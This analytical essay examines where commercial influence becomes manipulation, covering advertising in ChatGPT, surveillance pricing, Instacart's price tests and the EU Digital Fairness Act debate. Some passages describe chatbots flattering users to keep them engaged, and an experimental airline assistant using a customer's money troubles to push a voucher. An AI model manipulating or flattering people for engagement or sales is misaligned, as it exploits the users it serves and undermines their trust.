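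Klenk's definition partly avoids this problem because it covers only influence that has a goal, and predicting text is not in itself an attempt to affect a reader. But developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which gives the output a purpose beyond prediction. Whether a chatbot is then indifferent would depend on what the raters reward. The aim of revealing reasons helps to explain what the chatbot writes if raters prefer answers that explain things well, but not if they prefer flattery. Klenk lists the risk of defining manipulation too broadly as an unsolved problem.

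### Well-meant systems that mislead

Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells her she should be ashamed of the meal she ordered. Its makers may sincerely want her to be healthier, but on his account they would still be manipulating her if they chose shame because it works. He leaves open whether such influence might be legitimate when the user has willingly adopted it.

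A different case is a pharmacy chatbot designed to explain the risks of medicines as clearly as possible. It relies on an outdated leaflet and scares a customer away from a safe drug. The aim of showing her reasons does explain what the chatbot told her, so there was no manipulation, even though she is as misinformed as if someone had tricked her. Klenk says that his account covers only manipulative action and that a full theory would also need an account of being manipulated. It seems right to call the pharmacy case an error rather than manipulation, but the customer needs some other protection, such as a rule against misleading statements.

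A company that sincerely believes its warnings are sound but has never checked them is harder to excuse. Werner argues that accounts like Noggle's, which judge manipulation from the influencer's side, can't ignore whether the influencer's beliefs about the recipient's ideal state are valid. A similar objection applies to Klenk's account if a firm's untested belief that it is giving good reasons is enough to clear it of manipulation. But *Interpersonal Manipulation*, by Klenk, defines manipulation as negligent influence and looks at what manipulators fail to do, which could cover the firm if negligence includes failing to find out whether the reasons are good.

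### Advertising in ChatGPT

Chatbots that carry advertisements are a current test of this view, because the company that answers a user's question also earns money from what she does next. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026) announced a trial of advertisements for adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month Go plans, while more expensive plans would stay free of advertising.

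The company also set rules for the advertisements. They would appear below the answer with a clear label and would not influence the answer itself, which OpenAI said it optimises for what is most helpful. Advertisers would not see conversations, and users could turn off personalisation. During the test, the company would not show advertisements near topics such as health or politics, or to anyone who said they were under 18 or who it predicted was under 18. OpenAI added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

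OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and past reactions to advertisements. If several advertisers qualified, it showed the most relevant first. People on the free plan could opt out of advertisements if they accepted fewer messages a day.

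Advertising in ChatGPT grew quickly, and by the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from 21 October, reports advertising in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers, and 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August. In October, OpenAI also introduced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes the new format as bringing advertising into the processing time between prompts.

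Two other developments give further evidence of what the advertising system is built to achieve. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model now interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs auctions and places the advertisements. Auctions normally depend partly on what advertisers will pay, though they can also factor in relevance. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that advertisers can more easily send OpenAI data on conversions, meaning purchases or other results that followed an advertisement. OpenAI can therefore measure its advertising by sales as well as clicks.

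### What advertising revenue rewards

Before OpenAI's announcement, the Center for Humane Technology (2025), an American non-profit, imagined a young woman asking a chatbot how to impress at her first job interview. The chatbot starts with her clothes. She can't tell whether it does so because this is good advice or because fashion retailers bring in more advertising revenue than career counsellors. The Center argued that if revenue became a key measure of success, AI systems would learn ways of influencing people that no engineer had designed.

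OpenAI's separation of advertisements from answers responds directly to that kind of worry. If the company keeps to it, nobody will have paid for the advice about clothes. On Klenk's account, the assistant and the advertising system would then have to be judged separately. An assistant trained only to be helpful does not become manipulative because a labelled advertisement appears underneath. The advertising system is closer to manipulation, and closer still if it favours whatever gets clicks or sales over what suits the user's request.

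In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that advertising gives a company reasons to change the assistant itself, even if advertisers don't influence its answers. Longer conversations leave more room for advertisements. Users tell more to an assistant that seems to care about them, and what they disclose makes targeting more valuable. Users who grow attached are also less likely to leave. Labelling the advertisements would not reveal any of this.

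He quotes a researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that advertising based on what people confide has a "potential for manipulation that we do not have the tools to understand". He also notes that Facebook once promised users strong control over their data, but that the promise weakened as commercial incentives grew. Meta, Facebook's parent company, earned 99 per cent of its revenue from advertising in 2024.

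Some of Goutbeek's evidence points to a wider problem than advertising. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who had formed emotional bonds with it protested, and the company restored it within days. ChatGPT did not yet carry advertisements, but a company funded by subscriptions also gains when customers are too attached to leave. Advertising adds a reason to want more use from each person, because a free user who chats all day can see more advertisements, while a subscriber who does so for a fixed fee costs the company money.

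OpenAI responds that advertising is one source of income alongside subscriptions, business customers and developer fees, and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. It says its safeguards help to keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. In March it reported that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few advertisements. Those results suggest that the advertisements did not annoy users much, but they are weak evidence against manipulation, since people who had come to rely on a flattering assistant would presumably report that they trusted it.

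The mixed income makes OpenAI less dependent on advertisers than Meta is. But the pressure Goutbeek describes could shape the assistant even if nobody writes revenue into its training objective. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust recommender systems, and that this cycle may favour whatever strategies raise profits in the long run. The same could happen to a chatbot. If staff chose between two versions of ChatGPT partly by how many users came back the next day, they would select for behaviour that brings people back, including flattery. OpenAI's promise covers time spent but does not mention return visits or the number of conversations.

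Outsiders could put the same questions to ChatGPT on plans with and without advertisements and compare the answers. A difference would be worth investigating, although the plans differ in other ways. Finding no difference would prove little, because any pressure from advertising on a model that both plans use would affect both sets of answers. The measures that staff use inside the company to decide which version to release are more informative evidence. The Center for Humane Technology asks AI companies to disclose the signals they optimise their systems for, and for ChatGPT those would have to include these release measures.

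## The view that the line is harm to the consumer, tested on individual pricing

If harm to the consumer marks the line, outsiders should look at whether a company's customers ended up worse off. They can sometimes find this out, though they rarely see the measures the company uses to choose between versions of its software.

Of the 40 extra customers who stayed after the grocery firm's alarming message, some probably lost by staying and others gained. A member who orders every week may save more on delivery than her membership costs, while one who has already switched to another shop is paying for a membership she doesn't use. On this view, the same message would be manipulative towards one customer and harmless to the other, and the firm could tell them apart only from their orders over the following months. Prices are an easier test of the view, because anyone who knows what two customers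 paid can see who paid more.

### Nudging for profit

In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit the limits of consumers' thinking, for example by charging $9.99 because buyers see it as closer to $9 than to $10. Ryan Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, calls this "nudging for profit" and argues that computers have made it more dangerous. A salesperson can judge a customer by her watch and how she talks but can't rebuild the shop around her, and mass advertising has traditionally sent millions of people the same message. An online firm can study each customer and adapt to her automatically. Calo describes experiments in which software learns which kind of appeal works on each person, so that a toothpaste advertisement reads "best selling" for someone who follows the crowd and "while supplies last" for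 someone who worries about missing out.

Adapting to a customer can also be good service, as when a website adjusts itself for someone with poor eyesight. Calo therefore wants regulators and courts to intervene only where a firm's incentives clearly diverge from the consumer's. They diverge when a florist charges a customer more because she has just fought with her spouse, but not when a hospital searches its records for dangerous drug combinations. This is close to the view that a system's purpose decides where the line falls, but Calo uses incentives mainly to pick out suspect cases. He relies on harm to consumers' finances, privacy and autonomy to explain why the law should address them.

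A firm clearly harms consumers financially when it gets them to buy more junk food or cigarettes than they otherwise would. Calo finds financial harm harder to show when a customer pays more for something she would have bought anyway, since many economists would say this moves money from buyer to seller without wasting any. He replies that the cost may fall most heavily on the least sophisticated consumers, and that people will waste time protecting themselves, for instance by checking the same price in several browsers. He also accepts that some customers would pay less.

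### Products that look better than they are

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, worked out mathematically when a company that can predict its customers' mistakes will profit from them. In their model, an online platform has several products and repeatedly offers a user one of them at a price. Each product is either good (worth 1 to her) or bad (worth 0), and she learns which only by using it. Only a bad product ever shows faults, and it eventually will, but a "glossy" one has some feature that hides them for a while. The economists' examples include mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and often let them succeed early on.

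The user knows that glossy products exist and how common they are. She estimates the chance that a product is good and revises that estimate correctly, so it rises the longer she uses the product without bad news. The platform charges her exactly what she currently believes the product is worth.

Before AI, the platform knows no more than the consumer does. It offers the product she rates highest and switches to her next choice when bad news about the first arrives. She pays what she expects the product to be worth to her, and because her expectations are right on average, she breaks even on average.

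With AI, the platform has learned from similar users which products will be glossy for her. She doesn't realise this, so she reads nothing into what it offers. The result depends on her ignorance, because if she knew the platform had this information, she could treat any offer other than her own top-rated product as a warning, and the platform could not use it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the platform chooses. Suppose that half of all products are good and that half of the bad ones are glossy. The user gives each of two products a one-in-two chance of being good. The platform knows that one is glossy and therefore worthless. The other is not glossy, which rules out half of the bad products and raises its chance of being good to two in three.

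If gloss wears off within days, the user soon discovers that the glossy product is worthless and stops paying for it. The platform then earns more by steering her to the other product, which also suits her. But if gloss lasts for years, she sees no sign that the glossy product is worthless. Her estimate of it rises towards 0.67, and so does the price she is charged. The other product still has a one-in-three chance of disappointing her, so the platform takes less risk by steering her to the worthless one.

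Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When gloss fades quickly enough, AI leaves both the platform and the user better off. When gloss lasts long enough, the platform gains but the user loses more than it gains, because she spends her time on worthless products instead of ones that might have been good. Adding products can then make things worse if she has many to choose from and little idea which are good, because each addition gives the platform another chance of finding a glossy one.

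The proof cannot show how often any of this happens in real shops. The imagined platform has no competitors and can charge the user everything she thinks a product is worth. The economists leave open whether manipulation would last once users became accustomed to it. The model still helps locate the line, because the platform has the same data and the same profit motive whether it helps the user or harms her, and the difference is how long she stays mistaken.

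### Two buyers and one false warning

In the model, the user pays the full amount she thinks a product is worth, both before and after AI is introduced, so her loss comes from the product the platform steers her to. Personalised pricing can cost people money even when they make no mistake.

Suppose a product costs a firm 2 to make. Anna would pay up to 10 for it and Ben up to 7. If the firm must charge everyone the same, it can sell to both at 7 and make a profit of 10, or sell only to Anna at 10 and make 8. It charges 7, and Anna gets something worth 10 to her for 7, a gain of 3. If the firm can charge them different prices, it charges Anna 10 and Ben 7. Its profit rises to 13 and Anna's gain disappears.

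Now suppose that Ben would pay only 5. A common price of 5 would bring the firm a profit of 6, less than it makes by selling only to Anna at 10, so it charges 10 and Ben doesn't buy. With individual prices, it sells to Anna at 10 as before and to Ben at 5. Anna loses nothing, and Ben can buy. If the firm charged Ben slightly less than 5, he would also be better off.

In the final case, Ben again values the product at 7. The firm falsely tells him that the product is about to sell out, and in his hurry he pays 10.

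| What the buyers would pay | How the firm sells | Prices paid | Firm's profit | Buyers' combined gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 10, Ben 7 | One price | 7 and 7 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Anna 10, Ben 7 | Individual prices | 10 and 7 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Anna 10, Ben 5 | One price | 10, Ben doesn't buy | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Anna 10, Ben 5 | Individual prices | 10 and 5 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Anna 10, Ben 7 | False warning to Ben | 10 and 10 | 16 | −3 | 13 |

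Only the false warning adds a mistake. An economist who looked at just the total gain would miss it, because the total is also 13 when the firm deals honestly with the same two people. The total would fall only if the warning led Ben to buy something worth less to him than it cost to make.

The size of each buyer's loss doesn't distinguish the false warning from individual pricing either. Anna is 3 worse off when the firm stops charging everyone 7, and the false warning leaves Ben 3 worse off than if he hadn't bought. But Anna knows what she is getting and still thinks it worth the money, whereas Ben would have refused if he had known the truth. Anna's loss also depends on comparing her with a customer who pays 7, and it is not obvious that she was entitled to that price.

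Calo's florist example has the same difficulty. Calo defines digital market manipulation as exploiting the gap between how a consumer would act in her own interest and how a real person with predictable flaws acts when pushed. A customer who wants to make peace at home may really value the flowers more that evening. If so, the florist has taken advantage of her need, which may be mean, but he has not exploited a flaw in her judgment. If she is too upset to compare prices, the example fits the definition better.

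### What American regulators found

Surveillance pricing is the usual American name for personalised pricing. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that sell or advise on pricing tools to explain how the tools work. In January 2025 it published its staff's first findings (FTC, 2025), based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and the consultancy McKinsey. The companies together had at least 250 clients, such as grocery stores, clothes shops and online casinos.

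Some of the tools set prices for a whole group of stores. Others can use one shopper's location, past purchases, mouse movements or progress through a video to decide which products and discounts she sees. Several of the suppliers said their tools increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, and several claimed increases of 1 to 4 per cent in profit margins.

The FTC has to protect trade secrets, so its staff illustrated this with hypothetical cases, which differ in whether the customer makes a mistake. In one, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway. They pay more than occasional customers, as Anna did, but nobody has misled them. In another, a shop that has profiled someone as a new parent shows her expensive baby thermometers first. If she assumes that the first results are the most suitable, this is closer to the model of glossy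 products. In the third, a betting site detects a visitor moving his cursor to close the page and shows him popular sporting events to keep him there. This case looks the most like manipulation of the three, even though the site doesn't change any price.

The commission voted 3–2 to release the findings. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the staff were publishing early impressions and hypothetical cases instead of robust findings. Lina Khan, then chair, said in the FTC's announcement that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. The published evidence was weaker than her claim. It showed that the tools existed, had many clients and could be used this way, but some suppliers denied that theirs set individual prices, and the staff were still studying the effect on what people paid.

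### The Instacart tests

Instacart is an American service that delivers groceries from other companies' shops. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative tested Instacart's prices with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news outlet, and described the test in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In September 2025, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their Instacart baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. The test covered three Safeway and two Target stores. Of 437 participants, 193 sent complete and correct records.

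Shoppers saw differing prices for 74 per cent of the items. The gap between the lowest and highest price for those items averaged 13 per cent and reached 23 per cent. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62 per cent of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, while 8 per cent saw it at $3.99. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7 per cent on average, which Groundwork Collaborative converted into $1,200 a year for a family of four. A family would lose that much only if it kept seeing the higher prices. Shoppers with expensive baskets saw higher prices on most items but sometimes saw the lowest price on others.

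The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and a shopper's age, sex, race, income or past use of Instacart. The sample was too small and unrepresentative to rule out a weak link, but the result fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned prices at random. A small group of retailers was running A/B tests on prices with software from Eversight, which Instacart bought in 2022. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then admitted copying Target's public prices and testing how much to add to them.

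If Instacart's account is right, this was optimisation without personalisation, and some people paid more by chance rather than because the company had worked out that they would. They weren't mistaken about the product or its price, but they had no way of knowing that someone else could buy it for less. Instacart told retailers on its website, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

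The researchers also found that shoppers saw different "original" prices for the same item, which was more likely to mislead them. Every shopper at a Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. If the higher original prices were invented, some shoppers had a false impression of a bargain, and a few may have bought the ketchup because of it. Comparing what shoppers paid would not reveal this, because they all paid the same price.

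On 22 December 2025, two weeks after the findings came out, Instacart announced it was ending all tests of item prices. It said the tests had never used personal data and were not surveillance pricing, but had left some people questioning the prices they saw. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and food brands may still test discounts and promotions. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on these.

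### Notices and bans

Since November 2025, New York has required companies that use an algorithm and personal data to set a price to show customers the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", with some exemptions. Personal data under the law includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or device, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*.

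As Groundwork Collaborative points out, shoppers can't tell from the notice which data the company used or whether their price went up or down. Anna, charged 10, and Ben, charged 5, would read the same sentence, though it could still prompt both to check another shop. In January 2026 the state's attorney general complained that Instacart had put its disclosure on a page that customers could reach only by clicking fine print.

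The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued to stop the law, arguing that algorithmic pricing saves customers money. Law360's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. On appeal, a brief supporting the Federation argued that New York had failed to show that such advertisements hurt the public, according to a summary in WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) supported the law and described surveillance pricing as a way of finding the most that each person would pay. These claims are compatible, since a company that finds everyone's maximum will charge some people less than the common price and others more.

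In 2026 several governments went further and banned the practice. New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July that covers data gathered online and by cameras and sensors in shops. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes it as a ban for groceries. The law also put a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). New York's legislature passed a ban in June. Seattle's became law in October, and New York City's council approved one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5 (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The city could fine a company up to $1,000 per violation.

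New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that when corporations use your data to decide what you pay, "you only stand to lose". If Ben would pay only 5, he is a counterexample, because a strict ban would leave him without the product. The council partly allowed for this by exempting genuine and transparent discounts, such as loyalty programmes and reductions for students and veterans. But a firm can turn almost any set of individual prices into discounts. For example, it can list the product at 10 and send Ben a coupon for 3 off, so that both buyers pay what they would have paid under individual pricing. The ban's effect will depend on how strictly the city interprets "transparent".

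### Being watched without paying more

Some opponents of surveillance pricing object to the surveillance more than to the prices. In *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schwartz (2026) calls the practice one "bitter fruit" of companies' wider harvesting of personal data. On that view, much of the problem would remain even if a company stopped setting individual prices.

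Calo divides privacy harm into two kinds. Objective harm occurs when somebody uses information about a person against her, in a way she did not expect or was forced to accept. Subjective harm is the anxiety or embarrassment of believing that one is being watched, which consumers can suffer even if nobody is using their data. Instacart's customers may have suffered it if they suspected that the company was using what it knew about them to set prices, which it denied doing. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, welcomed New York City's ban partly because people would no longer have to guess whether their searches were affecting their prices.

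Calo also concedes that a customer suffers no subjective harm if she does not know that a firm is using her information, and no objective harm if the use benefits her. One of his examples is a hotel chain that remembers which guests need a hypoallergenic pillow.

Suppose the grocery firm secretly tracks its members' movements and works out which of them are seriously ill, but never uses the information, so nobody pays more or finds out. There is no privacy harm by Calo's account, yet most members would surely object if they knew, just as people object to a Peeping Tom whose victim never notices him. One explanation is the risk that the firm might be hacked or sold. Another, which Calo takes from the legal scholar Neil Richards, is that watching people changes the balance of power between them and the watcher. Many people would also say that the information was none of the firm's business.

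Any of these could make the tracking wrong, but it is still not manipulation, because the firm has not influenced anyone's decision. The remedy is also different. A rule that companies may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose would affect this firm, while a ban on personalised pricing would not. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest such a rule as one way to limit manipulation too.

### Harm without deception or pressure

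If a shop openly charges Anna 10 and she buys without being misled or pressured, the price may still be unfair, particularly for something she can't do without. Calling it manipulation adds nothing to that complaint and suggests that better information would help her, which it would not. Manipulation doesn't require harm either. The woman whose friends secretly posted articles about calories to keep her from drinking was better off as a result, but Susser and colleagues still had good reason to say that her friends manipulated her.

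Harm is more useful for deciding which cases of manipulation deserve a regulator's time. The European Union's AI Act does roughly this by making significant harm part of its test for banned manipulation. Calo likewise notes that American consumer law usually requires harm before allowing intervention.

A threshold of this kind works badly when a company takes a little from many people. Instacart said on its website that the price changes for any one shopper were "negligible", but that the data they produced across a network of stores "changes the game". If a false "only two left" notice costs a million shoppers 50 cents each, the company takes in half a million dollars, and perhaps no shopper has lost enough to complain.

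## The view that existing rules against deception are enough

A regulator can act against a false "only two left" notice without working out what each shopper lost, because consumer law already forbids misleading people. People who think these laws are enough want governments to enforce them and leave other sales methods alone. The grocery firm could then send its alarming message as long as it didn't mislead anyone, even if the message frightened some customers and the firm's software scored messages only on retention.

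Companies in the European Union have argued at length that existing rules against deception are enough. The European Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act from July to October 2025. It published its proposal on 11 November 2026, and according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would add nearly twenty obligations to the existing rules on unfair selling.

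### What companies told the Commission

CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and internet companies, makes the fullest industry case in *Navigating the Digital Fairness Act* (2025). It argues that EU law already covers the practices that worry the Commission, that some of the relevant laws are too new for anyone to know their effects, and that regulators should pursue large-scale abuses case by case. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), another trade association, listed manipulative design, false urgency and subscription traps among the practices that existing laws "explicitly" address. In a submission quoted in *Google and the Digital Fairness Act*, Google called those laws "a substantial foundation for addressing dark patterns" and asked for better enforcement and guidance before any new laws.

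Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, wrote that Apple, Google, TikTok and others had all told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. This describes Google's position fairly, but not Apple's. According to *Apple and the Digital Fairness Act*, Apple wanted "clear, enforceable rules" to stop unfair and deceptive personalisation, though it warned against defining dark patterns so broadly that privacy prompts would count. Apple markets its products on privacy, so limits on tracking would suit it better than they would suit companies that depend on targeted advertising. Mozilla's *Digital Fairness Act Consultation submission* (2025) went further and asked for a ban on manipulative design, including AI systems that steer users towards outcomes they did not freely choose. It also asked that platforms be required to show that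 their designs are fair.

Retailers responded similarly to the finished proposal. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three retail associations cite their own 2024 study, which concluded that existing law was largely adequate for dealing with dark patterns. One of their officials, Alexis Waravka, said the proposal would "mostly add disproportionate compliance costs on trustworthy retailers". The associations also complain that sellers based outside the EU ignore the present rules. They have a point, since those sellers would probably ignore new rules too.

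Most people who answered the consultation disagreed with the industry. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) counts 1,733 responses, excluding an organised campaign, and reports that 72 per cent wanted new binding rules on dark patterns and 70 per cent on unfair personalisation. But three-quarters of these respondents were consumers who had chosen to take part, and the Commission warns that they do not represent the EU's population. The advertising association IAB Europe (2025) also complained that the consultation's design could distort the evidence.

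The businesses that responded were divided. Among respondents who wanted the EU to do something about dark patterns, 14 to 22 per cent of large companies supported action on any particular pattern, compared with 32 to 73 per cent of small and medium-sized ones. The groups were small, with 50 large companies and 41 smaller ones.

### Selling as influence, and what personalisation is good for

All sellers try to influence people to make money. BVDW (2025), a German association of digital businesses, accepts that design should be transparent and fair to users but adds that it always serves economic interests too. CCIA Europe points out that physical shops don't have to explain why they put a product on a particular shelf, and argues that online sellers should have the same freedom.

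The comparison with a supermarket works for a website that shows everyone the same page. Shoppers in a supermarket all see the same shelves, so a journalist or inspector can walk in and look at them. An online shop that changes what it displays for each visitor is much harder to inspect.

Companies have a stronger case when they defend personalisation itself. Google says it turns the information online "into something manageable and usable". Personalised advertising also helps pay for services that people use for free, and CCIA Europe argues that it lets businesses make better use of small marketing budgets. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) agree that personalisation shows people more relevant content and saves them time searching, and conclude that it is not a problem "as such". They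 note that charging people different prices can bring in customers who could not afford the common price, as it did with Ben in the earlier example.

Busch and colleagues nevertheless find that EU laws, even taken together, do not provide a complete framework for harmful personalisation. They are particularly worried about "persuasion profiles", which companies could use to build a different dark pattern for each person. Apple, TikTok, Temu and others supported their project, so hostility to the industry is unlikely to explain their conclusion.

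The report's recommendations would keep most of the benefits, since a shop can recommend running shoes to a runner without knowing her emotional state. People could easily opt out of personalised advertising. Online platforms are already banned from profiling minors to target advertising at them, and from profiling anyone using sensitive data such as health or religion. The report recommends extending these bans to other traders and also banning personalised advertising that exploits a person's vulnerabilities, including temporary ones such as emotional distress.

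### Customers who learn, leave and complain

Another argument is that the market punishes manipulative companies. A customer who feels tricked can cancel, warn others and buy elsewhere, so a company that depends on repeat business has good reason to treat her well. CCIA Europe commissioned a survey of about 10,500 Europeans to support this. In the previous year, 76 per cent had unsubscribed from paid services they found deceptive, and 65 per cent had left a negative review.

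These people were clearly not helpless, but if the figures are right, at least three-quarters of them had been paying for a service they came to see as deceptive. The survey also could not count deception that people hadn't noticed.

Instacart's price tests show that complaints can work well, since bad publicity was enough to end the tests without any new law. But complaints depend on someone discovering the practice, and no shopper could have discovered these tests from her own screen. Companies also run far too many tests for researchers and volunteers to check them all.

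Customers also can't learn from a mistake until they discover it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, users came to harm when a product's faults stayed hidden for long enough. A grocery customer who stays because she fears losing her delivery slot may never discover that she would have got one anyway. Her groceries arrive each week, and she may even give the firm a good review.

*The collective welfare dimension of dark patterns regulation* (Di Porto, 2024) argues that dark patterns, besides harming individual customers, reduce trust in markets and promote unfair competition, and that existing laws cannot deal with these collective effects. A rival grocer that sends only plain cancellation messages might lose business to the firm that sends the alarming one, and its customers' ability to switch would not help it.

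### Whether "manipulation" is too vague to forbid

A company needs to know in advance what the law forbids. Regulators can compare a claim with the facts, look for a fee missing from the first page, or count the steps needed to cancel. They have no equally simple way to tell whether a message appealed enough to a customer's capacity for reflection.

De Posson (2023), in *Dark Patterns Protecting Consumers Without Hindering Innovation*, makes a version of this argument about dark patterns, a concept she considers inherently vague and without a basis in law. She would define them as designs that intentionally distort the average user's behaviour "for manipulative purposes". She would prohibit only designs that are illegitimate in every situation, so that a company acting in good faith could still ask for users' location or remind them to review their privacy settings.

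Philosophers' disagreements support her point about vagueness. The alarming message probably isn't manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, but El-Sayed and colleagues might class it as fearmongering, and Klenk's answer would depend on why the firm chose it. A marketing department could hardly be expected to settle a question that specialists disagree about.

But her own definition has two weaknesses. It uses the word "manipulative" to explain what a dark pattern is, so it is unclear wherever the meaning of manipulation is unclear. It also requires intent, which would excuse a firm whose software wrote the alarming message and kept it because it scored well.

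Vagueness is also a problem for the existing rules. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check of EU consumer law* (2024) says that the main consumer directives are worded too broadly for online practices, and that companies cannot use them to decide how to design a page. Goutbeek concludes that the new act should consist of clear prohibitions rather than further principles.

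The industry also dislikes many of the specific rules. CCIA Europe opposes a compulsory cancellation button and prefers the principle that leaving should be as easy as joining. Google objects to letting people cancel long-term discounted plans at short notice because it thinks companies would stop offering the discounts. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission's Recent Pledge* (Peters, 2026), CCIA Europe's Alexandre Roure warns that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could also prohibit reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication, an extra check when logging in. He is right that a precise rule can prohibit harmless designs. Lawmakers could exempt security reminders, though too many exceptions would make the rules hard to follow again.

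Google told the Commission that broad definitions of consumer vulnerability might be "extremely hard to enforce". Peters reports that the November proposal counts personal "misfortune" and financial distress as vulnerabilities, and expects platforms to foresee them where they reasonably can. CCIA Europe says this could force companies to monitor people more closely to find out who is vulnerable.

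That is a serious objection to making companies look for vulnerable customers, but a much weaker one to forbidding them to exploit what they already know about a customer. In the experiment by Jiang, Li and colleagues, the airline could have stopped its assistant from using the customer's money troubles to promote the voucher without collecting any more information about her.

### How well the existing rules have worked

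From May 2022 to October 2024, the Commission's Fitness Check examined whether three directives on unfair selling, consumer rights and contract terms still protect people online. The Commission found that the directives' aims were still sound, that the directives had given consumers and businesses some certainty, and that their benefits to society balanced their costs. But it rated their effectiveness as "limited".

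The European Commission estimated that online problems cost consumers €7.9 billion a year, and called that figure conservative. It works out to roughly €18 for each person in the EU, which is consistent with many small losses that few people would bother to complain about. Complying with the three directives costs businesses between €511 million and €737 million a year, and only 10 to 18 per cent of traders reported high costs.

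Comparing the two sums can't show that stricter rules would pay for themselves. The €7.9 billion covers many kinds of online problem besides manipulation, and consumers lose it under the present rules, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss new rules would prevent.

The evidence has other weaknesses. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that the numerical analysis was based mainly on opinions and said the report should not present its evidence as robust. For example, Commission material on the Fitness Check reports that 37 per cent of consumers had the impression that a company knew their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. Some of these consumers may have been mistaken, and others may have been targeted without noticing. A separate Commission study from 2022 examined websites and apps directly and found at least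 one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the most popular ones. That suggests the existing rules haven't stopped the practice, although a single dark pattern may be trivial.

Both sides use the Fitness Check's findings that public and private enforcement is insufficient and that courts have decided too few cases about online selling. EUbusiness reports that the retailers' association EuroCommerce therefore considered a new law premature until authorities had tried to enforce the old ones. *European Commission reveals blind spots in protecting consumers online*, by the federation of consumer groups BEUC, agrees that existing law is a necessary safety net but says it urgently needs updating.

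The Fitness Check suggests that better enforcement alone would not be enough. Anyone who brings a case takes a considerable risk and faces a difficult burden of proof, partly because nobody knows how the general rules apply to a new design. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) warns that authorities may have to argue each case individually even under the ban on dark patterns in the Digital Services Act, a newer EU law for online platforms.

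Goutbeek gives TikTok as an example. The Commission had opened four investigations into the company since 2024, and by November 2025 only one had reached a final decision. That one concerned a scheme that paid users for screen time, which TikTok quickly withdrew. The features that had prompted the first investigation were still in the app. A company that continually tests new designs can replace a design long before a case about it ends.

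Regulators would benefit from more staff and stronger powers under any set of rules, and the industry is right to ask for consistent enforcement. But where a practice is common and plainly harmful, a specific ban would mean regulators didn't have to prove the same point against each company.

### True statements that exploit a weakness

Existing rules against deception cover more than lies. CCIA Europe points out that EU law can treat a factually correct message as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead to a decision she would not otherwise make. This partly answers critics of this view, who often object that a company can exploit people without lying to them.

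That could cover the alarming message if slots rarely run out, because customers would get a false idea of the risk. A regulator could compare the message with the firm's delivery records and would not need a theory of manipulation. The same approach might work for a warning that a tiny risk will "triple".

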